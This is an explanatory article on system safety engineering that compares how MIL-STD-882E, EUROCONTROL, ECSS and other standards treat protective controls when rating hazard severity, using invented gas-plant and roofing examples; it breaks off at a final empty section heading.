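# Should a hazard's severity rating count protective controls and escape options?

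## What severity measures and what the dispute is about

System safety engineers list the ways a machine, plant or vehicle could hurt people or damage property. They rate each of these hazards for severity, which is how bad the outcome would be, and for likelihood. They use the two ratings together to decide how much attention the hazard gets. By the time they do the rating, most systems already have some protection, such as a guard, an alarm, a way out, or a person ready to press a stop button. Engineers disagree about whether that protection may lower the severity rating.

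In an invented example, a chemical plant keeps a toxic gas under pressure and pipes it past a workshop where six people work. If a joint in the pipe failed, gas could fill the workshop at a concentration that kills within minutes. A gas detector on the wall sets off an alarm. The workshop also has a refuge room (a "safe haven" in the trade) at the far end, with a sealed door and its own air supply.

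Most of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, here pressurised gas close to people and behind a joint that can fail. A *mishap* is the event that does the harm, here the gas poisoning the workers. If the joint fails at night when the workshop is empty, the hazard is the same, but the mishap is a broken pipe and some lost gas. *Severity* is the size of a mishap's consequences. *Likelihood*, which the standard calls "probability", is how often the mishap is expected to occur or how probable it is. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood.

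A *control* is anything people put in place or do to prevent a mishap or reduce its harm. The Department of Defense uses the term "mitigation measure", and under its definition such a measure can make a mishap either less severe or less likely. Much of the disagreement is about whether alarms and refuges reduce severity or likelihood.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the analyst has counted the controls. The term is still common, but the US military dropped it from its standard in 2012. Rodriguez (2012) gave the reasons in *MIL-STD-882E*, presented to an industry conference. Since 2007, defence policy had required an official to accept the risk before any exposure of people to a known hazard, but the concept of residual risk called for acceptance at only one point. The concept had also encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for improvements. The 2012 edition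 uses *initial risk* (the first assessment, kept as a fixed baseline), *event risk* (the risk of a particular configuration during, say, a test) and *target risk* (the level the manager plans to reach). The definition of initial risk leaves open whether to count an alarm already in the drawings.

### The severity categories and the risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of the criteria in that row.

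| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
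| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

One death is enough for the top category, and six deaths put a mishap no higher.

The analyst then picks a likelihood level and reads the risk level off a matrix. The numerical ranges below are examples from an appendix. Programmes may also use verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for Occasional.

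| Likelihood | Example probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
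| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that designers have removed altogether. The Department of Defense does not allow a hazard to be rated F on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment.

The same equipment can receive three different risk levels, depending on how the rating treats the alarm and the refuge. Suppose the plant's engineers put the chance of a release into an occupied workshop at 1 in 200 over the life of the plant, which is Occasional. Without the alarm and the refuge, the release would kill people, so a rating that ignores them is 1C, a High risk. If the engineers count them and expect everyone to reach the refuge and lose a few days' work with sore lungs, the severity drops to Marginal and the code becomes 3C, a Medium risk. They could instead leave the severity at Catastrophic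 and lower the likelihood. If the protection fails one time in twenty, for example, the chance of a fatal release is 1 in 4,000, which is Remote, and the code becomes 1D, a Serious risk.

The matrix gives analysts a reason to care whether a control is credited to severity or to probability. The risk of a Catastrophic mishap never falls below Medium, however unlikely the mishap becomes, unless someone eliminates the hazard. Low appears only in the Negligible column, so an analyst under pressure to report a low risk can do so only by lowering the severity.

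The department amended the standard in September 2023, chiefly to cover harm to civilians from military operations. Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, and none alters the severity categories or the matrix. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition was then possible but still needed approval.

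### Rating the gas release with and without its protection

Some engineers rate the harm as if the alarm and the refuge did not exist. The result, called the *unmitigated severity*, is Catastrophic for the gas release. A European space rule also excludes escape from the rating, and older definitions of severity are close to this view. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition of the US standard, bases severity on the "worst credible mishap" that a hazard could cause. A definition by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in Ladkin (1998), goes further and uses the worst possible accident with the environment "in its most unfavorable state".

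Neither wording quite settles the matter. Leveson's definition assumes the worst environment, but the detector and refuge are arguably part of the plant. Ladkin describes a common way to separate a system from its environment, which is to include in the system whatever the engineers can more or less control. By that test the refuge is part of the system and the wind is not, so assuming a hostile environment does not by itself rule out the refuge. Under the 1993 wording, the answer depends on whether it is credible that the alarm fails to sound. It usually is, since detectors do fail, and in that case the worst credible mishap is still fatal.

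The practical case for the unmitigated rating is that protections fail, sometimes together. *What is System Safety?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pressure tank with two relief vents. A computer opens one vent and a human operator opens the other, but both rely on the same pressure sensor. If it reads too low, both vents stay shut and the tank can burst. The workshop has a similar weakness. A rating of Marginal assumes that all its protections work, but people who hear no alarm may not head for the refuge in time.

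Other engineers rate the harm they expect with the alarm and refuge in place. Nobody intends to run the plant without them, so a rating that assumes they are missing can look like a poor guide to the real plant. Protection also affects how much harm people suffer. *What is System Safety?* gives the examples of a reactor that catches fire but does not explode because emergency cooling came on, and a car that hits an obstacle more slowly because the driver took avoiding action. Almost anything with enough stored energy can kill someone if every safeguard is missing, so unmitigated ratings tend to fall in the top category, which makes them less useful for comparing hazards. With unmitigated ratings, a plant owner who pays for a refuge also sees no change in severity, which is discouraging if the refuge would save six lives.

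The chapter's event tree, a diagram of what can follow from a hazard, illustrates the dispute. It starts from damaged electronics. If the protective devices survive, nothing dangerous happens, which is Severity 0. If the device against residual current (current leaking into parts that should not carry any) is broken, someone may get a shock, which is Severity 1. If the device against excess current is broken, there may be a fire, which is Severity 2. An engineer who ignores the protection reports the fire, while one who trusts it reports Severity 0. Both know about the other branches, but each has to drop some of them to report a single category.

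### What the rating is for

Engineers use severity ratings for at least three tasks: deciding how much safety work a system needs, ranking hazards, and asking someone in authority to accept the remaining risk. There is no strong reason why one way of rating should suit all of them.

The unmitigated rating is much better for deciding how much safety work to do, because the alternative is circular. Suppose that software runs the gas alarm. The Department of Defense bases the depth of software checking on the severity category and the software's degree of control, and leaves likelihood out of that first assessment. Software whose display calls for immediate action by an operator falls in the second-highest control category. If the gas release counts as Catastrophic, the developers have to analyse the alarm software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.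 If the release counts as Marginal, they still have to do the testing, but they don't have to analyse the design or the code. But the release is Marginal only if the alarm works, so the engineers would be checking the alarm less because they had assumed that it works.

Something similar happens with training. The department advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone when a hazard is Catastrophic or Critical. If the alarm and the refuge were removed, only an evacuation drill would remain. If an analyst then rated the hazard Marginal because of the drill, the advice against relying on training alone would no longer apply.

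It is less clear which rating to use for ranking hazards. Suppose the plant also has an unguarded press that could take off a worker's hand, with a likelihood of Occasional. Losing a hand is a permanent partial disability, so the press's severity is Critical, its code is 2C and its risk is Serious. Without mitigation, the gas release is rated High and ranks above the press. If the alarm and refuge lower the severity of the release, it is Medium and ranks below the press. If they lower its likelihood, the two hazards tie at Serious. A manager with money for one improvement should probably compare the current risks, counting working controls, and may well decide to buy a guard for the press. A manager deciding which equipment must never miss its maintenance needs the unmitigated ranking, since six people could die if the gas alarm failed, while the press has no protection to maintain. Either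 ranking can be useful, provided that the analyst treats every hazard the same way.

Before a programme exposes people to a known hazard, an official has to accept the risk of the plant as people will actually run it, so the rating used for acceptance needs to count the controls. How the analyst counts them affects who signs. In Rodriguez's scheme, a High risk goes to the acquisition executive of the military service or agency concerned, a Serious risk to the programme executive office, and a Medium or Low risk to the programme manager. If the invented plant belonged to a defence programme, rating the release 3C would let the programme manager accept it. Rating it 1D would send it to the programme executive office, and a representative of the people exposed would also have to agree formally. The 1D rating looks like the more informative record, because whoever signs it can see both that the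 release could kill and that the protection makes a death unlikely. The 3C rating records only a few lost work days and omits the possibility of six deaths.

The question also applies to AI systems, where the main control is often a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. If an AI system recommends a fatal dose of a drug and a pharmacist would probably notice, the analyst has to decide whether to base the severity rating on the patient's death or on a corrected prescription. On its system safety pages, the Department of Defense calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and AI features.

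## Stating the event and the outcome to be rated

The engineers who rate the gas release 3C and those who rate it 1D can agree on every fact about the plant. Their ratings differ partly because they describe the event differently. Analysts have to write down an event before they can rate its severity, and those who write down different events will often disagree about severity without noticing why.

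### The fall and the safety net

Bell argued in *Mythbusting*, an article for a British health and safety magazine, that controls can sometimes lower severity, and gave the net under building work as one example. Many readers replied, and one attributed the disagreement to how people state the risk. If the event is "a fall from height", the net lowers its severity, because landing in a net does less damage than landing on concrete. The reader preferred to call the event "hitting the ground after a fall from height", because the impact is what injures people. The net then lowers the likelihood, because fewer falls end on the ground.

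The two ratings can give different risk levels for the same job. Suppose that a roofing job carries a 1 in 500 chance that someone goes over the edge, that hitting the ground is fatal, and that the net fails to hold one falling worker in twenty. An analyst who rates the fall, and expects a sprained ankle and a few days off work, writes Marginal and Occasional, which is 3C on the US military matrix, a Medium risk. An analyst who rates hitting the ground writes Catastrophic and multiplies 1 in 500 by 1 in 20 to get 1 in 10,000, which is Remote. That is 1D, a Serious risk. Both analysts have counted the net, but the first rating leaves out the deaths when the net fails, and the second leaves out the sprained ankles of workers the net catches.

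The same confusion appeared in a discussion on the forum of IOSH, a British body for safety professionals. joanjones (2020) asked whether the severity of falling off a roof stays the same once the worker wears a harness attached to a fixed line. Several members said that it does, because a person who falls from a given height suffers the same injury whatever the controls. joanjones kept replying that the severity must come down, since the job no longer starts from an unprotected roof. The others seem to have been rating the outcome of a fall, while joanjones seems to have been rating the outcome of a day's work on the roof, which is usually better with a harness.

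Later in the discussion, a member called chris42 wrote that replacing a tiger with a kitten lowers the severity of a bite. Another member objected that a kitten makes it a different scenario. chris42 then suggested titling the assessment "Owning an animal". The swap lowers the severity under that title, but if the title were "Being bitten by a tiger", the swap would remove the event.

Two comment threads can't show how common this is, but EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management in Europe, describes something similar among professional assessors. Its *Severity Classification Scheme* tells groups that cannot agree on a severity to record the differing views, and says they usually disagree because members hold different, unstated assumptions.

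### Where in the chain the event begins

Many safety methods treat an accident as a chain. In the gas plant, the chain might run from a cause, such as corrosion in a pipe joint, through the hazard to the mishap. The *hazardous event* comes between the hazard and the mishap, when the hazard gets out of control. In this example, the joint gives way and gas escapes. On the roof, the chain might run from a loose tile, through work beside an open edge, to a fall and then an impact.

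A control that acts before the stated event can only make that event less likely, and one that acts afterwards can only change its consequences. The table applies this to a roof with a guard rail and a net, assuming the analyst rates the outcome expected when the controls work.

| Event on the form | Effect of the guard rail | Effect of the net |
|---|---|---|
| A worker stumbles near the edge | Lowers severity | Lowers severity |
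| A worker falls over the edge | Lowers likelihood | Lowers severity |
| A worker hits the ground | Lowers likelihood | Lowers likelihood |

If the form reads "a worker dies after hitting the ground", the wording fixes the severity and no control can change it. Another of Bell's readers made the general point that controls can only make an outcome less likely if the analyst has specified it, but can shift the outcomes towards milder ones if the event has many possible outcomes. This reader thought that everyone in the argument was correct within their own way of thinking. That seems a little too generous, because some of them were defending a rule for all cases.

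People also start the chain of events at different points. In ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a panel of the United Nations aviation agency warns that people often confuse hazards with consequences. An engine shutdown in flight may be a hazard to the pilot, but it can also be a consequence of a missed maintenance task.

EUROCONTROL's *Safety Objectives Specification* places the hazard at the boundary of whatever system the analyst is assessing. The hazard results from failures inside the system combined with outside events. For a whole air navigation service, the hazard might be a total loss of air traffic management for more than 30 minutes. For the equipment that processes flight plans, it might be an update that arrives more than 30 minutes late. A hazard in this sense is closer to the hazardous event in the chain above than to a standing condition.

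The choice of system boundary determines whether a control reduces the hazard's effects or makes the hazard less likely. If the system is only the gas pipe, the hazard is a gas release, and the alarm and refuge are outside barriers that reduce its effects. If the system also includes the alarm and refuge, the hazard is gas reaching people who have not taken shelter, and they make that less likely.

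Severity and likelihood also have to describe the same thing, but they don't always. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment Matrices* notes that the likelihood in a workplace assessment may be that of the harm or of the hazardous situation. *CAP 760* (2010), from the British aviation regulator, the CAA, avoids the mismatch by having analysts estimate both the severity and the likelihood of the hazard's consequences. In the roof example, an analyst who pairs the sprained ankle with the 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the ground has counted the net twice, and one who pairs death with the 1 in 500 chance of a fall has not counted it at all.

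### Which outcome to rate

Analysts who agree on the event must still choose which outcome to rate, because a fall into a net can end in a sprain or a death. They could rate the worst outcome imaginable. In *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives*, EUROCONTROL calls this the worst case and observes that for many air traffic hazards it could be an accident, the top severity class. Rating hazards this way does little to distinguish them.

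EUROCONTROL prefers the *worst credible case*. "Worst" means the most unfavourable conditions, such as extremely heavy traffic or extreme weather. "Credible" means it is not unreasonable to expect that combination of conditions during the system's operating life. Assessors generally don't have to assume that unrelated failures happen at the same time. EUROCONTROL accepts that the judgement is partly subjective and that no universal rule determines what counts as credible. It says "realistic" or "reasonable" would have worked as well, but it kept "credible" because the word was already in use.

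Other organisations ask for a milder outcome. *How to Assign Severity and Likelihood to Issues When Assessing Risk*, a guide from the software vendor ASMS Pro, tells users to rate the most likely negative outcome. EUROCONTROL's own guidance on incidents that have already happened, *Risk Analysis Tool*, asks for their "most probable consequences". *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), falls somewhere in between. Analysts grade severity by the number of possible deaths and then judge the probability of the "worst likely" accident.

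For the roofer with the net, the most likely outcome of a fall is a sprained ankle, even if the net fails two times in five. The most likely outcome is therefore a poor guide to hazards that occasionally kill. ICAO lists rating only a harmless consequence, when worse ones could realistically occur, among the typical mistakes that inspectors find.

There is a reasonable case against always assuming death, though. In the discussion that joanjones started, peter gotch argued that analysts should not default to death for a motorway crash at 70 mph, because only about 100 of the roughly 2,000 people who die on British roads each year die on motorways. He may be right, but his figures don't establish it. Severity depends on how often a crash at that speed kills, and a road can have few deaths simply because it has few crashes.

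The remaining option is to keep every outcome and give each its own probability. For a fall into the roofer's net, that means a sprain 19 times in 20 and a death once in 20. This loses the least information but requires numbers the analyst may not have.

### How EUROCONTROL sets a limit on a hazard

EUROCONTROL uses severity to set a *safety objective*, which is the highest frequency at which a hazard is acceptable. *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives* gives four ways to do this. The quantitative and criticality methods use all the effects of a hazard, while the prescriptive and qualitative methods use only the worst credible effect.

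In the quantitative method, the analyst lists every effect and puts each in a severity class, from 1 (accidents) to 5 (no immediate effect on safety). The analyst then calculates Pe, the probability that the hazard, once it has occurred, produces that effect. The organisation has already set a safety target (ST) for each class, which is the highest acceptable frequency of effects in that class. The analyst divides the target by Pe for each effect and takes the lowest result:

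SO = min (ST / Pe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard leads to an accident once in 10,000 occurrences and to a serious incident once in ten. The targets are one accident per 100 million flight hours and one serious incident per million. The accident target would allow the hazard once in 10,000 hours, but the serious incident target allows it only once in 100,000, so the serious incident sets the objective even though the accident is worse. EUROCONTROL does not simply rate the worst case because a less severe effect can require the stricter limit when enough effective barriers stand between the hazard and an accident.

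Now suppose one of those barriers deteriorates, and the hazard leads to an accident once in 100 occurrences. To meet the accident target, the hazard can now occur only once in a million hours, so that target determines the objective. The accident's severity remains Class 1 throughout, and the barrier's effect is counted only in Pe.

The criticality method replaces the calculation with estimates. Analysts place Pe in a broad band and look up a letter in a matrix, from A for very high criticality to D for minor. In EUROCONTROL's sample matrix, which uses fictitious numbers, an accident scores A if it follows at least one in 100 occurrences of the hazard. It scores C if it follows fewer than one in a million, and it never scores D.

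The main difficulty with both methods is finding the probabilities. EUROCONTROL concedes that analysts can't always calculate them, especially where a barrier depends on people or software. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that likelihood can't be predicted with any accuracy, because historical data describe past systems and new ones usually differ from them. She considers likelihood a bigger problem than severity.

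The prescriptive method needs no separate figure for Pe. Experts choose the worst credible effect, then look up the maximum frequency for its severity class in the organisation's *Safety Objective Classification Scheme*. The qualitative method works the same way but uses words instead of numbers, from "extremely rare" for Class 1 to "numerous" for Class 5. Both methods are quicker, but they have to assume the same Pe for every hazard in a class. If that assumption is wrong, the organisation will build too much protection into some systems or too little into others, and EUROCONTROL says the organisation will discover this only after years of monitoring.

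A cautious way to fill in the table is to set Pe at 1, as EUROCONTROL does in a worked example in *FHA*. Every occurrence of the hazard then counts as if it produced the worst credible effect. In the example, the target for a control centre is at most one accident in about 216 years. With Pe at 1, a hazard may occur no more often than the target for its effect. If only one occurrence in 100 led to the accident, the hazard could occur 100 times as often under the same target.

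### Whether "credible" already counts the controls

Setting Pe at 1 does not necessarily exclude barriers from the assessment, because the experts have already chosen the worst credible effect by then, and barriers may have influenced their choice. All four of EUROCONTROL's methods begin with a list of effects that takes account of barriers outside the system. For the prescriptive and qualitative methods, EUROCONTROL says that Pe is "somehow" included in the choice of severity.

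The severity classes take controls into account. In *Severity Classification Scheme*, an undetected misleading indication or a failure with no contingency measures points to Class 1, while a clearly announced failure with a reliable automatic fallback points to Class 4. Someone who later sees only "Class 4" can't tell a minor fault from a dangerous one with a good alarm.

EUROCONTROL tries to keep some of this out of the all-effects methods. It stars the row for detection and diagnosis and instructs analysts, in the text, to use starred rows only when looking for the worst credible effect. The caption under the table seems to give the opposite instruction, but the text makes more sense because the all-effects methods deal with likelihood separately. However, the row for contingency measures has no star, so a fallback system could lower both an effect's severity class and its Pe.

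The safety net example shows how a control can lower a severity rating through the word "credible" alone. If the net fails one time in twenty, most analysts would accept a fatal fall as credible. If it fails one time in 10,000, the chance of a fatal fall on the job is 1 in 5 million, which many analysts would call not credible. The worst credible outcome is then a sprained ankle, so the severity drops from Catastrophic to Marginal, even though nobody recorded a reduction for the net.

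The result also depends on how much roofing the rating covers. A national contractor that did 10,000 such jobs a year for 50 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one death of this kind. That death may well be credible for the contractor under EUROCONTROL's test, which covers the whole operating life, but it isn't for a builder with one roof to repair.

Judging whether an outcome is "credible" often involves counting controls, and the form may not show this. The analyst can check by imagining each control absent in turn and asking whether a worse outcome becomes credible. If it does, the severity rating already includes credit for that control. The analyst can also keep controls out of the rating by applying "credible" only to conditions such as weather, traffic and the number of people present, and deciding separately which controls to count.

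### The objection from Pasquini, Pozzi and Save

Pasquini, Pozzi and Save (2011), in *A critical view of severity classification in risk assessment methods*, make a more basic criticism. They examined the safety assessment techniques then in use, particularly chain-of-events models, severity classes and the worst credible effect. They concluded that these methods tend to assume a straight line from a single hazard, considered in isolation, to a particular consequence. In their view, this neglects the complexity of the real system and gives too little say to operational experts, who understand the concrete situations in which danger arises. The paper proposed distinguishing different types of hazard and combining the analysis of single functions with the study of concrete operational scenarios.

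In a hypothetical case, a flight plan update arrives late while a controller is covering an unfamiliar sector. Either problem alone is usually manageable, but together in heavy traffic they may bring two aircraft dangerously close. An analyst who rates each problem separately could put both in a low severity class and never record the possible near-collision.

EUROCONTROL's procedure partly meets the objection. *Safety Objectives Specification* requires operational staff, such as controllers and pilots, to attend any group session that identifies effects or judges their severity. It also recommends brainstorming to find hazards that a function-by-function search would miss. Mehadhebi similarly argues that the search for hazards in new air traffic systems should go beyond technical failures, because past accidents often arose from complicated interactions between people and software. But methods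 that rate the worst credible outcome still give each hazard a single severity class, and ICAO acknowledges that risk matrices handle combinations and sequences of risks badly.

The criticism is strong against relying on a chain of events to discover hazards, but weaker against using one to state a hazard already found. Operational staff may describe a far richer scenario than an engineer working through a list of functions, but whoever rates that scenario still has to say which event and which outcome the rating refers to.

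### A form of words for the event

EUROCONTROL's *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives* provides a standard sentence for safety objectives that states the hazard, the operating environment and the highest acceptable frequency. One example limits how often a total loss of radar separation lasting more than one minute may occur in a named sector.

The rating can depend heavily on how long the event lasts. In another of EUROCONTROL's examples, losing a function for less than 10 seconds is Class 4, losing it for 10 seconds to 2 minutes is Class 3, and losing it for 2 to 10 minutes is the more serious Class 2. A loss of more than 10 minutes is Class 4 again. EUROCONTROL doesn't explain why, but by then controllers may have switched to a backup or cleared the airspace, in which case the rating again includes a control.

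The likelihood needs a unit too. An example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses a likelihood of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year on one site. Without the period and the site, two raters could use the same number for very different amounts of exposure.

A statement that covers all of this, including the controls, could take the following form:

> In [place and conditions], with [people exposed], [event and duration] leads to [outcome]. The rating treats [named controls] as [absent / present but able to fail / certain to work]. The likelihood is the chance of this outcome per [period or unit of use].

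Before filling it in, a group can draw an event tree, which EUROCONTROL recommends for agreeing on the system's scope, the outside barriers and the operating conditions. For the gas plant, one branch of the tree would give this statement:

> During a day shift, with six people in the workshop, a pipe joint fails, gas fills the room, and at least one person dies. The rating assumes that the detector and the refuge are present but can fail. The likelihood is the chance of this outcome over the life of the plant.

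With the earlier figures, the first statement is rated 1D. A second statement would describe the same event and controls, but with everyone reaching the refuge and some people losing a few days' work. Its likelihood is just under 1 in 200, so its code is 3C. The two ratings that seemed to conflict are now on separate lines, each with its own outcome. An engineer who wants the unmitigated rating can change "present but able to fail" to "absent" in the first statement, which changes the code to 1C.

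## Rating severity with no controls counted

Some organisations settle the choice between "absent" and "present but able to fail" by requiring a first rating that leaves the protection out. One of the plainest versions comes from ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry write common standards. ECSS told analysts not to lower a severity rating because of "warning devices, crew safe haven, or crew escape capabilities" (clause 6.4.1d of its safety standard, ECSS-Q-ST-40C, 2009 edition). Under that clause, the gas release in the workshop is Catastrophic, however good the detector and the refuge are.

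In the European categories, Catastrophic includes any permanently disabling injury as well as death, so the unguarded press that could take off a worker's hand moves up from Critical, its American rating, to Catastrophic. Critical covers injuries and illnesses that disable someone temporarily. The two lowest categories don't cover harm to people, so even an analyst who counted the refuge and expected only a few days of sore lungs would probably have to rate the release Critical.

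The dispute in European space projects is therefore mostly about a single step, from Catastrophic to Critical, which changes how many failures or errors a design must tolerate. Designers must ensure that no combination of two independent failures or operator errors has catastrophic consequences, but only that no single failure or error has critical consequences.

The rule is older than the 2009 edition. ECSS (1996), the first edition, had almost the same sentence but referred to lowering the "hazard level", which ECSS (2002) changed to the "hazard severity level". The 1996 wording suggests the rule's purpose, because the hazard level in that edition also determined how many credible failures a product had to tolerate. An engineer who lowered the level because of an escape hatch could have built a spacecraft that tolerated fewer failures.

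There is another good reason for such a rule in human spaceflight. In 2009 ECSS also required every crewed mission to provide safe haven, escape and rescue functions. If those functions could lower severity, nearly every crewed vehicle could get a lower rating just for meeting another part of the standard.

### What the rule leaves open

Part of clause 6.4.1d denies credit to design features that make a hazardous event less probable "but which do not affect its severity". That qualification would be pointless unless some design features affect severity, so the clause implies that those features may count. Another clause of the same edition supports this reading, because it requires designers who cannot eliminate a hazard to reduce its severity by changing the design so that a less threatening hazard takes its place. In the gas plant, the owner could switch to a gas that only irritates the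 lungs, or keep so little gas in the pipe that a full release could not reach a lethal concentration.

The part about warning devices and refuges has no such qualification. These can affect how much harm people suffer, since six workers in a sealed room with clean air will be hurt less than six workers outside it. ECSS excluded them anyway, so the exclusion is a policy about which kinds of protection can lower the rating and doesn't follow from the meaning of "severity".

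ECSS doesn't explain the policy in the clause, but the excluded items usually help only if people notice the danger and act in time. That fits ECSS's order of preference for controls, which is design features, then automatic safety devices, then warning devices, then special procedures. *Standardization training program Q-40 discipline* (Nardi, 2023), a set of slides for a European Space Agency course, adds crew escape and safe haven to this list, below warning devices and just above special procedures.

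An automatic shut-off valve is harder to classify. Suppose the gas pipe has a valve that closes when the flow surges, so that a broken joint releases an unpleasant amount of gas rather than a lethal one. The valve is not a warning device, a refuge or a means of escape, and it affects the severity of the release. Under a literal reading of clause 6.4.1d, the valve can lower the rating, even though valves sometimes stick. An engineer who takes the rule to mean "assume that every control is absent" would object, but the wording provides little support for that reading. The clause also doesn't mention protective equipment such as gas masks.

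### Different rules for functions and software

Two other clauses of the 2009 edition treat controls differently. One, clause 6.5.1b, covers *safety-critical functions*, which are jobs the system does, such as holding the cabin pressure, whose failure or wrong operation could have catastrophic or critical consequences. Analysts identify these functions without counting any hazard controls, planned or already in place. This exclusion is broader than the one in clause 6.4.1d and would apply to the shut-off valve too.

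Clause 6.5.6.3a, on software, does allow controls to be counted. Analysts judge how critical a piece of software is by looking at the whole design, and they may consider back-up or emergency procedures, hardware *inhibits* (devices that block a dangerous action) and the "time to effect" (how long the failure takes to do harm).

The two clauses are consistent because they are for different decisions. A function's rating records what could happen if nothing stopped the failure, while the software's rating determines how much care developers must take over that one component. Suppose software controls a cabin heater, and a separate thermostat cuts the power if the cabin gets too hot. The function "control the heater" is still just as dangerous, because losing control of the heater could kill the crew. But a software fault alone can't overheat the cabin, so it seems reasonable to demand somewhat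 less of the software than if it were the only protection.

### The 2017 revision

ECSS's *Safety* (2017) deleted clause 6.4.1d. The change log lists the deletion without giving a reason. ECSS's *Active Standards* still listed the 2017 revision as the current edition in June 2026, so an analyst who cites the clause as a current rule is out of date. The revision may soon be superseded, because ECSS plans to publish the next issue of its standards on a digital platform by the end of 2026.

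New clauses partly make up for the deletion by putting a similar bar on functions. Analysts now list the hazardous events and rate their severity, and each function takes the highest severity of any event it can cause. They must do this without counting any "compensating provisions", the standard's term for things that prevent or mitigate a failure. Clause 6.5.1b also remains. ECSS defines a hazard control as a preventive or mitigating measure that avoids the events or interrupts their progress towards harm, and a refuge fits that definition. Under a new note, analysts also may not use a low likelihood to downgrade a function.

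Some hazards don't come from a function, though. A solar flare can irradiate a crew while every system on board works perfectly. The severity clause no longer explicitly forbids counting a radiation shelter when rating such an event, but the text doesn't make clear whether the deletion permits it. The severity to be rated is still that of "potential consequences", which arguably include those for a crew member who doesn't reach the shelter.

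Nothing in the training material suggests that the practice has changed. In Nardi's list of the steps of a safety analysis, analysts assign severity right after identifying the hazards, five steps before they identify the controls. Analysts who work in that order have no list of controls to count when they choose the severity, although they may well have some in mind.

For software, the revision replaced a single sentence about back-ups and time with a table. Category A software needs the most rigorous development.

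| What could prevent or mitigate the software failure | Function with catastrophic consequences | Function with critical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software is the only means of performing the function | Category A | Category B |
| Hardware or an operational procedure | Category B | Category C |
| Other software | Category B, with the other software in Category A | Category C, with the other software in Category B |

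ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2017), a handbook that accompanies the standards, gives three examples of compensating provisions:

- a hardware thermostat that keeps the temperature within limits, whatever the software commands
- a monitoring program, known as a "safety bag", that checks another program's outputs and blocks dangerous ones
- a procedure with detailed checks that stop dangerous commands from reaching the spacecraft.

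Compensating provisions lower the software's classification by only one category. Heater software with all three kinds of protection would still be in Category B if overheating could kill someone.

Developers also have to show that the protection works in all conditions, except when it fails itself, and that it acts in time. The handbook warns against the common excuse that engineers can always patch the software. Suppose a fault puts a satellite into safe mode, a minimal state it can survive for only seven days. The possibility of a patch counts only if the team can show that in every case it could find the cause, correct the software, verify the correction and upload it within those seven days.

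The scheme gives a procedure the same credit as a thermostat, although ECSS itself describes special procedures as the least effective kind of control. Because the demonstration leaves out failures of the protection, a thermostat that sticks one time in ten could also, in principle, earn as much credit as one that almost never sticks.

But the scheme mostly avoids the circular reasoning of checking an alarm less carefully because engineers have assumed it works. If they give the heater software a lower category because of a monitoring program, the monitor has to meet the standard for the worst failure it prevents, so they still do the most demanding checks, but on the monitor.

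### Recording ratings before and after controls

A severity rating that excludes controls helps designers, but the official who accepts the risk needs a rating that includes them. Analysts can record both.

The US Department of Energy uses an unmitigated analysis, which considers an accident without the controls meant to prevent it or limit its effects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US commercial spaceflight, describes the paired approach in its advisory circular AC 437.55-1, where analysts record severity and likelihood before mitigation and again afterwards. The car industry's ISO 26262 also leaves planned safety mechanisms out of the first rating, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable rule for medical device software.

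With the invented figures for the gas plant and the US military matrix, a before-and-after row could look like this:

| Event and outcome | Before controls | Controls | After controls | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a day shift, a pipe joint fails, gas fills the workshop and at least one of six people dies | Catastrophic, Occasional (1 in 200): 1C, High | Gas detector and alarm; refuge with its own air supply | Catastrophic, Remote (1 in 4,000): 1D, Serious | The protection fails one time in 20 |

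A reviewer can see exactly how much credit the assessment gives the alarm and the refuge, and can challenge it. If tests showed that the protection failed one time in four, the chance of a fatal release would be 1 in 800. That likelihood is still Occasional, so the risk would go back to High.

A form with only one rating can hide whether that rating counts controls. Nardi includes a sample hazard report about materials on a crewed module that give off gases and contaminate the outside of the space station. The severity is Critical, the likelihood is Remote, and the control is a limit on how much material may escape into the vacuum. The form doesn't show whether contamination is Remote because of that limit or would have been Remote without it. The likelihood rating probably counts the control, since the report is closed and engineers have verified the control.

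Recording two ratings doesn't settle whether a refuge can lower severity. The FAA's format has a place for severity after mitigation, where an engineer could write "Marginal" because of the refuge. But "Catastrophic" would still appear in the same row, so a reviewer could ask why the second rating no longer counts the deaths.

### Reasons for leaving controls out

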